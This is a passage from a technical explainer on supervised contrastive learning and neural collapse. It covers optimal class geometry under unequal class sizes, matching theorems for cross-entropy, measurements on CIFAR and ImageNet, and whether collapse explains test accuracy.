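Ending the network with a ReLU also removes the dependence on class size, since the orthogonal frame is then optimal for any class sizes. Nguyen and colleagues prove this for their whole family of losses, if d is at least K.

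### Two classes

With two classes, the only angle to choose is the one between them, and widening it always lowers the loss. The SupCon optimum is therefore two opposite points, however unequal the class sizes, though trained networks can end up far from it.

In *A Tale of Two Classes* (2025), Mildenberger, Hager and colleagues took three pairs of classes from iNaturalist, such as bees and wasps, and varied the smaller class's share of a fixed total number of images. They trained a 50-layer network, fitted a linear classifier on a small balanced subset and measured accuracy on a balanced test set, where guessing gives 50%.

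| Dataset | Smaller class | SupCon | Weighted cross-entropy | Supervised Minority | Supervised Prototypes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plants | 50% | 93.7% | 81.1% | – | 95.1% |
| Plants | 5% | 56.2% | 61.4% | 89.8% | 88.7% |
| Plants | 1% | 54.4% | 60.1% | 85.4% | 83.4% |
| Insects | 1% | 56.4% | 62.8% | 78.8% | 73.7% |
| Animals | 1% | 56.9% | 57.3% | 75.3% | 73.0% |

SupCon fell behind weighted cross-entropy when the smaller class had about 20% of the images. At 1%, nearly all of SupCon's embeddings had gathered at one point. Only about half of an image's nearest neighbours belonged to its class, and two views of an image were almost never each other's closest match.

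Mildenberger and colleagues attribute this to small gradients. They prove that an image's gradient in the last layer is at most one divided by its number of positives. When one class fills most of the batch, its images have so many positives that their gradients become tiny.

Training may also make so little progress because reaching the minimum lowers the loss much less when the classes are unequal, even though the minimum is in the same place. If all points coincide, moving the two classes to opposite ends of the sphere lowers the full-batch loss at τ = 0.1 by 0.69 when the classes are equal in size, by 0.20 when the smaller class has 5% of the points, and by 0.06 when it has 1%.

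Both of their fixes use the self-supervised loss to keep the large class from collapsing:

- Supervised Minority applies SupCon only to anchors from the small class. Anchors from the large class use the self-supervised loss.
- Supervised Prototypes places two fixed points at opposite ends of the sphere, one per class. An image feels a pull towards its class's point only while their cosine is at most 0.5, and the self-supervised loss applies throughout.

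Supervised Minority beat SupCon by 18 to 34 points at shares of 5% and 1%. BCL also helped, but less, reaching 71.3% on plants at a 1% share.

The results on medical images were more mixed. In detecting past heart attacks, where 4% of patients were positive, the area under the ROC curve (50 for guessing, 100 for perfect ranking) rose from 61.9 with SupCon to 77.9 with Supervised Prototypes. For bone fractures, with 21% positive, Supervised Minority scored 82.3, below SupCon's 84.8, and an older method that limits the number of positives per anchor scored best, at 88.2.

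These fixes do not restore the collapsed optimum. Supervised Minority spreads out the large class by design, yet it still separates the two classes far better than SupCon did.

### Do the results agree?

The three theoretical papers make different assumptions.

| Source | Loss | Points compared | Positives of an anchor | Dimensions needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vock and colleagues | SupCon, any τ | A finite dataset, all at once | Every other point of its class | K |
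| Nguyen and colleagues | A family that compares one positive with k negatives | Random draws from any distribution, finite or infinite | One random point of its class | K − 1 |
| Jeong and colleagues | SupCon, BCL and FBCL, τ = 1 | One batch that contains every class | Every other point of its class in the batch | K − 1 |

The papers agree that classes collapse at the optimum and that unequal class sizes break the simplex under the standard losses. The theorems of Vock and colleagues and Jeong and colleagues overlap most, because a batch that contains every class is mathematically the same as a small full dataset. Jeong and colleagues show that the simplex is not optimal when class sizes differ, but they do not find the optimal arrangement for SupCon.

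Of these results, the merging threshold transfers least well to SupCon. The loss of Nguyen and colleagues compares a small-class anchor's positive with the average negative, and most negatives come from the large class. In SupCon, the anchor's positives also compete with the other small classes in the denominator, which pushes the small classes apart. With three classes of 2,700, 150 and 150 images, Nguyen and colleagues' loss merges the small classes, while SupCon at τ = 1 leaves them 35 degrees apart.

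None of the three describes the optimum for training on random batches. The averaging argument of Vock and colleagues still applies to the average loss over all batches of a given size, so collapsed classes remain optimal if d is at least K. The best angles depend on the batch size as well as the class sizes, because each anchor's loss depends on how many other examples from its class are in the batch.

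## How does this relate to neural collapse, and do trained networks get there?

Classifiers trained with ordinary cross-entropy also drift towards a collapsed simplex, and researchers noticed this before anyone had proved it for SupCon. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training networks after they had stopped making mistakes on the training set. In this terminal phase, the training error stays near zero while the loss keeps falling. Across three architectures and seven standard datasets, they tracked the last-layer features, which are the numbers that the final linear classifier receives. They named the pattern they found neural collapse, and it has four parts:

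1. The features of each class converge to their average.
2. The class averages, measured from the average of all features, converge to the corners of a regular simplex.
3. The classifier's weight vectors converge to the class averages, up to scale.
4. The classifier's decision reduces to choosing the class whose training average is closest.

The SupCon theorem for balanced classes gives the first two properties. The other two make sense only after someone adds a classifier, since SupCon has none. If the features form a collapsed simplex and we train a linear classifier on them using cross-entropy and weights of limited length, the best weight vectors are the class points scaled by a common factor, which is the third property. The fourth follows from the third. The squared distance from a feature h to a class point μ is |h|² + |μ|² − 2h·μ, and all class points have the same length, so the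 closest class point also has the largest dot product with h.

The second property is slightly weaker than the SupCon optimum, because Papyan, Han and Donoho subtract the overall average first. The orthogonal frame that is best for non-negative outputs also meets this weaker condition, so a network can show full neural collapse and still have a SupCon loss slightly above the minimum.

### The same result for cross-entropy

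Graf and colleagues proved a theorem for cross-entropy alongside the one for SupCon. The features are again free points, now anywhere within a distance ρ of the origin, and the classifier has one weight vector per class and no bias terms. For balanced classes with K at most d + 1, the average loss is at least

log[1 + (K − 1)·exp(−ρ·√K·‖W‖/(K − 1))]

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. An arrangement reaches this value if and only if the classes collapse to a regular simplex of radius ρ and each weight vector is the same positive multiple of its class point.

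Three inequalities are enough to derive the bound. Write w_y for the weight vector of class y and w̄ for the average weight vector.

- An example with feature z and class y has the loss log[1 + Σ exp(z·(w_l − w_y))], where l runs over the other classes. By Jensen's inequality, the sum is at least (K − 1)·exp(−K·z·(w_y − w̄)/(K − 1)).
- The dot product z·(w_y − w̄) is at most ρ times the length of w_y − w̄. It reaches this value only if z has length ρ and points in the same direction.
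- Jensen's inequality applies again across examples. With balanced classes, this leaves the average length of w_y − w̄ over the K classes. That average is at most ‖W‖/√K, with equality only if the weight vectors sum to zero and have equal lengths.

The second step shows why this proof is easier than the one for SupCon. An example's cross-entropy depends on its own feature and the weights but not on other examples, so each feature can be optimized independently. Under SupCon, an anchor's best position depends on every other point in its batch, which is why Graf and colleagues had to count how often pairs of points appear in the same batch.

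Cross-entropy also lacks a built-in scale. Once a classifier gets every training example right, doubling all its weights lowers the loss without changing any prediction, so the loss has no minimum unless something limits the lengths. Graf and colleagues give two ways to do this. The first caps the length of each weight vector at r, which turns the bound into

log[1 + (K − 1)·exp(−Kρr/(K − 1))]

This is the SupCon minimum for large classes with ρr in place of 1/τ, apart from the fixed term log(M − 1). So SupCon at τ = 0.1 has the same scale as a classifier with ρr = 10.

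The second adds a penalty λ‖W‖² to the loss, as most training does in practice. The best weight length r then solves

2λr = ρ / [exp(Kρr/(K − 1)) + K − 1]

For ten classes and ρ = 1, a penalty of λ = 0.001 gives r ≈ 4.2, which corresponds to τ ≈ 0.24, and λ = 0.0001 gives r ≈ 6.0, or τ ≈ 0.17. Like the temperature in SupCon, the penalty changes the minimum loss but not the arrangement of the features. In a simulation with three classes in a plane, the loss and the weight lengths closely matched these formulas over a range of λ.

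The limit on the features is necessary too. If only the weights carry a penalty, a network can shrink them and enlarge the features by the same factor, which reduces the penalty without changing the predictions. Koromilas and colleagues say this is why standard cross-entropy training fails to reach the simplex. Graf and colleagues note that normalization layers at the end of a network often limit the features anyway.

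### How close networks came in 2021

Graf and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each loss. They applied SupCon directly to the network's 512 output features, without a projection network, using τ = 0.1 and batches of 256.

| Loss | Lowest possible value | After 100,000 steps | After 500,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 0.0000764 | 0.000248 | 0.000227 |
| SupCon | 824.487 | 824.731 | 824.523 |

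The SupCon values are totals over the 256 anchors of a batch, and Graf and colleagues estimated the measured ones from 1,000 batches. Nearly all of SupCon's 824 is the fixed part of the loss, so it is misleading to compare the two rows by noting that cross-entropy ended at three times its minimum and SupCon within 0.03% of its own. A fairer comparison uses the drop in loss from all points coinciding to the simplex. After 100,000 steps, the cross-entropy network had less than 0.01% of that drop left and the SupCon network about 0.04%, so both ended very close to their minimum, with SupCon no closer than cross-entropy.

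The estimates are also noisy. The lowest possible loss of a batch depends on how many images of each class it contains, and a rough calculation gives a standard error of about 0.07 for 1,000 random batches. Because this network's outputs are non-negative, its true average loss must be at least about 0.07 above the simplex value. The estimate after 500,000 steps is 0.04 above the simplex value, so part of the apparent progress must be sampling noise.

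The angles are more informative. With SupCon, the class averages were much closer to a simplex than with cross-entropy, and images were closer to their class average. With cross-entropy, the classifier's weights reached the simplex on average, but the features deviated slightly from it. Fixing the weights at a simplex before training tightened the classes but otherwise changed little.

Even with SupCon, the class averages on CIFAR-10 fell visibly short of the simplex. Graf and colleagues attribute this to the network's non-negative outputs, which cannot form the 96-degree angles of a ten-class simplex. With CIFAR-100's 100 classes, the simplex angles are only 90.6 degrees, and the shortfall was too small to notice.

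### Measurements from 2026

Koromilas and colleagues trained the same type of network for 1,000 epochs and compared SupCon with several classification losses, including two of their own. Their two losses normalize every feature and every class's weight vector to length 1, which closes the loophole in cross-entropy. NormFace, an older loss, does the same and is otherwise cross-entropy with a temperature.

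Their first loss, NTCE, reverses the comparison by using a class's weight vector as the anchor and an image of that class as the positive. The denominator contains every image in the batch instead of the K classes, which gives each anchor many more negatives. Their second loss, NONL, is the same except that the denominator leaves out images of the anchor's own class, so the loss doesn't push those images away from their weight vector.

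The table gives their results on CIFAR-100. The effective rank counts the directions in which the class averages vary, as in Thayani's experiments. The distance measures how far apart images of the same class are.

| Method | Effective rank of class averages (simplex: 99) | Distance within classes (collapse: 0) | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 57.1 | 1.05 | 72.1% |
| Classifier fixed at a simplex | 94.8 | 0.61 | 72.1% |
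| NormFace | 96.2 | 0.06 | 72.4% |
| NTCE | 99.0 | 0.05 | 72.9% |
| NONL | 99.0 | 0.06 | 73.6% |
| SupCon | 66.7 | 0.34 | 73.9% |

On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, SupCon's class averages reached the full rank of 9. On CIFAR-100 they were well short of the simplex, and the classes had not collapsed. If 0.34 is an average squared distance between unit vectors, it corresponds to a cosine of 0.83. At τ = 0.1, classes this loose raise the SupCon loss by less than 1% of the possible drop, as calculated earlier, so minimizing the loss does little to tighten them.

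Koromilas and colleagues nevertheless describe SupCon's within-class collapse as superior, based on the effective rank inside each class, which was 7.5 for SupCon, 13.6 for NormFace and 96.4 for cross-entropy. But effective rank counts the directions in which a class spreads and ignores how far it spreads, so a tiny cloud spread in 14 directions scores worse than a large one spread in seven. By distance, NormFace's classes are nearly six times tighter than SupCon's.

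These results fit poorly with the idea that training normally ends in neural collapse. Cross-entropy networks reached an effective rank of only 57 out of 99, and their classes stayed widely scattered. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* goes further, reporting that direct inspection of the feature layers of deep networks does not support the neural-collapse hypothesis. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as collapse, since a quantity can shrink throughout the terminal phase, as Papyan, Han and Donoho found, and still be far from zero when training stops.

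### Does a nearly minimal loss mean near-collapse?

The 2021 theorems cover only exact minimizers, and a trained network never reaches one. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning*, prove a result for arrangements that are merely close to optimal. Their loss compares each feature with the average of its own class and with k class averages drawn at random. Features have length at most R, so R² plays the part of 1/τ. For balanced classes in at least K − 1 dimensions, the minimum is again the collapsed simplex. If the loss is within ε of that minimum, then

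(mean squared distance of features from their class average) + (squared length of the overall average) ≤ 2·exp(2R²)·ε

A similar bound, with the constant 8·exp(4R²), limits how far the dot products between class averages can be from those of a simplex.

The proof uses a single number, D, to combine how far the squared lengths of the class averages fall below R² with the squared length of the overall average. Scatter within a class shortens its average, so D also limits the scatter. Jensen's inequality bounds the loss from below by a convex, increasing function of D. This function lies above its tangent at D = 0, so the loss rises at least in proportion to D. The tangent's slope is at least exp(−2R²)/2, which gives the constant in the bound.

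That slope is tiny at low temperatures. The constant is about 15 for R² = 1 but nearly a billion for R² = 10. At τ = 0.1, the bound would not be useful until the loss was within about 10⁻⁸ of its minimum.

For SupCon on a full training set, the lower bound from the balanced proof gives a more usable answer, because we can solve it exactly instead of taking a tangent. Let e be the amount by which the loss exceeds log(M − 1), for large classes. Then e is at least log[1 + (K − 1)·exp(−g/τ)], where g is the gap between the average cosine within classes, s⁺, and the average cosine between them. By the squared-length inequality, g is at most s⁺·K/(K − 1). Together these give

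s⁺ ≥ ((K − 1)/K)·τ·log[(K − 1)/(exp(e) − 1)]

The table shows the lowest possible average cosine within classes, for ten classes.

| Loss above the minimum | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.40 |

A nearly minimal loss forces the classes to collapse almost completely at τ = 0.5, but only to be fairly compact at τ = 0.1. After 100,000 steps, the SupCon network of Graf and colleagues had a loss about 0.001 per anchor above the minimum. If the full-batch formula carries over to their batches, this guarantees only that the average cosine within classes is at least roughly 0.8.

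The guarantee depends on the labels. For the self-supervised loss, Wang and colleagues construct embeddings whose loss is within any chosen ε of the minimum. Each class consists of pairs of opposite points along perpendicular axes, so every class average is zero. A classifier that compares images with the class averages therefore gives every class the same score. The construction needs more dimensions as ε shrinks.

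### The class averages as a classifier

If SupCon gathers each class around its average, those averages could serve as the classifier, with no further training. Koromilas and colleagues, whose tests of this method came up earlier, justify it with a theorem about a prototype loss. Write μ_c for the average embedding of class c. The prototype loss of an anchor of class y is

log[(M − 1) + M·Σ exp((zᵢ·μ_c − zᵢ·μ_y)/τ)]

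where the sum runs over the other classes c. They prove that, for balanced classes, SupCon and the prototype loss have the same minimizers.

They conclude from this that SupCon optimizes the class-average classifier throughout training, not only at the minimum. The theorem alone cannot support that conclusion, because the negatives-only loss of Luthra, Yang and Galanti has the same minimizer as SupCon, yet training with it led to quite different embeddings.

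The published proof also has a gap. It compares both losses with a third expression and infers that all three have the same minimum, but the third expression can be lower when classes are spread out. A shorter argument closes the gap and also supports part of the stronger claim. The average μ_y includes the anchor itself, whose cosine with itself is 1, so zᵢ·μ_y is at least the anchor's mean cosine with its positives. Applying Jensen's inequality to the positives and to each of the other classes then gives, for every anchor and every arrangement,

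(SupCon loss) ≥ (prototype loss)

The steps of the balanced proof show that the prototype loss has the same lower bound as SupCon, and that only the collapsed simplex reaches it. So the two losses have the same minimizers, and a low SupCon loss guarantees a low prototype loss at any point in training.

This limits the share of training points that the class averages can misclassify. If an anchor's dot product with another class's average is at least as large as with its own, its prototype loss is at least log(2M − 1), which is more than log 2 above the floor of log(M − 1). The misclassified share is therefore at most e/log 2, with e as before, for any temperature and any number of dimensions. At e = 0.01 that is 1.4%. Class averages can thus classify the training set accurately long before the classes have collapsed.

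Koromilas and colleagues' accuracy figures support their claim that the usual linear classifier is redundant better than their claim that it is harmful. The classifier's weights did not line up with the features, with misalignment scores of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 1.03 on CIFAR-100, where 0 is perfect alignment. Yet it was just as accurate as the class averages on every dataset except ImageNet-100.

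### Random labels

Graf and colleagues also trained networks with a growing fraction of the labels randomized, and counted the steps until the network made no mistakes on the training set. With cross-entropy, the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the fraction of random labels. With SupCon it grew faster than that, and on CIFAR-10 with more than 80% random labels, the network did not fit the training set within the step budget.

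They attribute the difference to the number of constraints. Cross-entropy constrains each image separately, whereas SupCon pulls together every pair of images in a class, so a wrong label creates conflicts with thousands of other images. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images and about 12.5 million pairs, while a CIFAR-100 class has 500 images and about 125,000 pairs. This fits the observation that SupCon ran out of steps only on CIFAR-10. The explanation is plausible, but two datasets that also differ in other ways are a weak test of it.

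The free-embedding theorems don't predict any of this, because when embeddings can move freely, labels only determine which points belong to the same class. As long as the classes stay balanced, the optimum for random labels is the same collapsed simplex as for true labels, with exactly the same loss.

### Does the minimum explain good test accuracy?

Several findings suggest a link between collapse and accuracy on new images. Test accuracy keeps improving during the terminal phase, as the classes collapse. Donoho attributes better generalization, robustness and interpretability to the simplex geometry in his abstract for the Simons Foundation's *Mathematics of Deep Learning Seminar*. In AIhub's 2022 interview *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks*, the team behind a follow-up study reported that collapse also occurs on test images, but much more slowly.

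Graf and colleagues found that networks closer to the simplex had lower test errors. With cropped and flipped training images, SupCon's error was 5.7% on CIFAR-10, against 6.2% and 6.3% for the two versions of cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100 it was 24.9%, against 26.3% and 27.0%. Without cropping and flipping, the three methods were within half a percentage point of one another on CIFAR-100. They leave open whether the link between closeness to the simplex and test error holds in general.

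Koromilas and colleagues argue that better simplex geometry improves results on later tasks, and some of their results support this. On ImageNet, accuracy was 75.4% with cross-entropy, 76.7% with NTCE and 76.5% with NONL. When they froze the trained networks and fitted new classifiers on eight other image tasks, the mean score was 67.0 for cross-entropy and 70.7 for NONL. NTCE also reduced an error score on blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged images from 80.1 to 77.6.

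Other results from the same experiments count against a link between simplex geometry and higher accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the network with its classifier fixed at a simplex had a much more simplex-like geometry than cross-entropy but the same accuracy. On the eight further tasks it scored 54.6, more than 12 points below cross-entropy. SupCon had the highest accuracy on CIFAR-100, although its class averages were much further from a simplex than those of NTCE and NONL. On ImageNet it reached 75.1%, slightly below cross-entropy. The losses that produce a simplex also differ from cross-entropy in other ways, such as temperature and number of negatives, so their gains may not come from the geometry.

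SupCon and cross-entropy share an optimal arrangement, so the arrangement cannot explain why one does better than the other. Graf and colleagues draw this conclusion and suspect the difference comes from how the two losses behave during training. A network that fits random labels perfectly can also approach the same minimum as one that fits the true labels, even though it has learned nothing that would help with new images.

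Experiments with true labels show the same thing less dramatically. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review, discusses ResNet-18 networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with three optimizers. All of them collapsed on the training set, but their test performance differed. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) distinguishes collapse on training images from collapse on test images. Only training collapse occurred reliably across many datasets and architectures. More training collapse sometimes went with worse test performance, both on the same task and after transfer to a new one, which fits the disadvantage of collapse for subclasses described earlier.

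Exact collapse on test images is a much stronger condition. If every test image were mapped to its class's training average, the nearest-average rule would make no mistakes, so a network with a 5.7% test error cannot satisfy it. Test collapse cannot explain good accuracy because it is largely another way of describing good accuracy.

The rise in test accuracy during the terminal phase of training, while neural collapse sets in, still needs an explanation. *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges* (2023) noted that no rigorous theory accounted for it. Wang and colleagues come closest to linking a contrastive loss to performance on new data. They study a supervised loss whose negatives come only from other classes, and bound the expected classification loss on new data of a classifier built from the class averages. That loss is at most the lowest expected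 contrastive loss the network can achieve, plus an error term.

The error term shrinks as the number of training examples grows, but it increases with the flexibility of the network. If the embeddings can move freely, it never becomes small, because they can fit any labels. The 18-layer networks of Graf and colleagues also fitted largely random labels, which suggests that the term is large for real networks too, unless something about training restricts what they learn.
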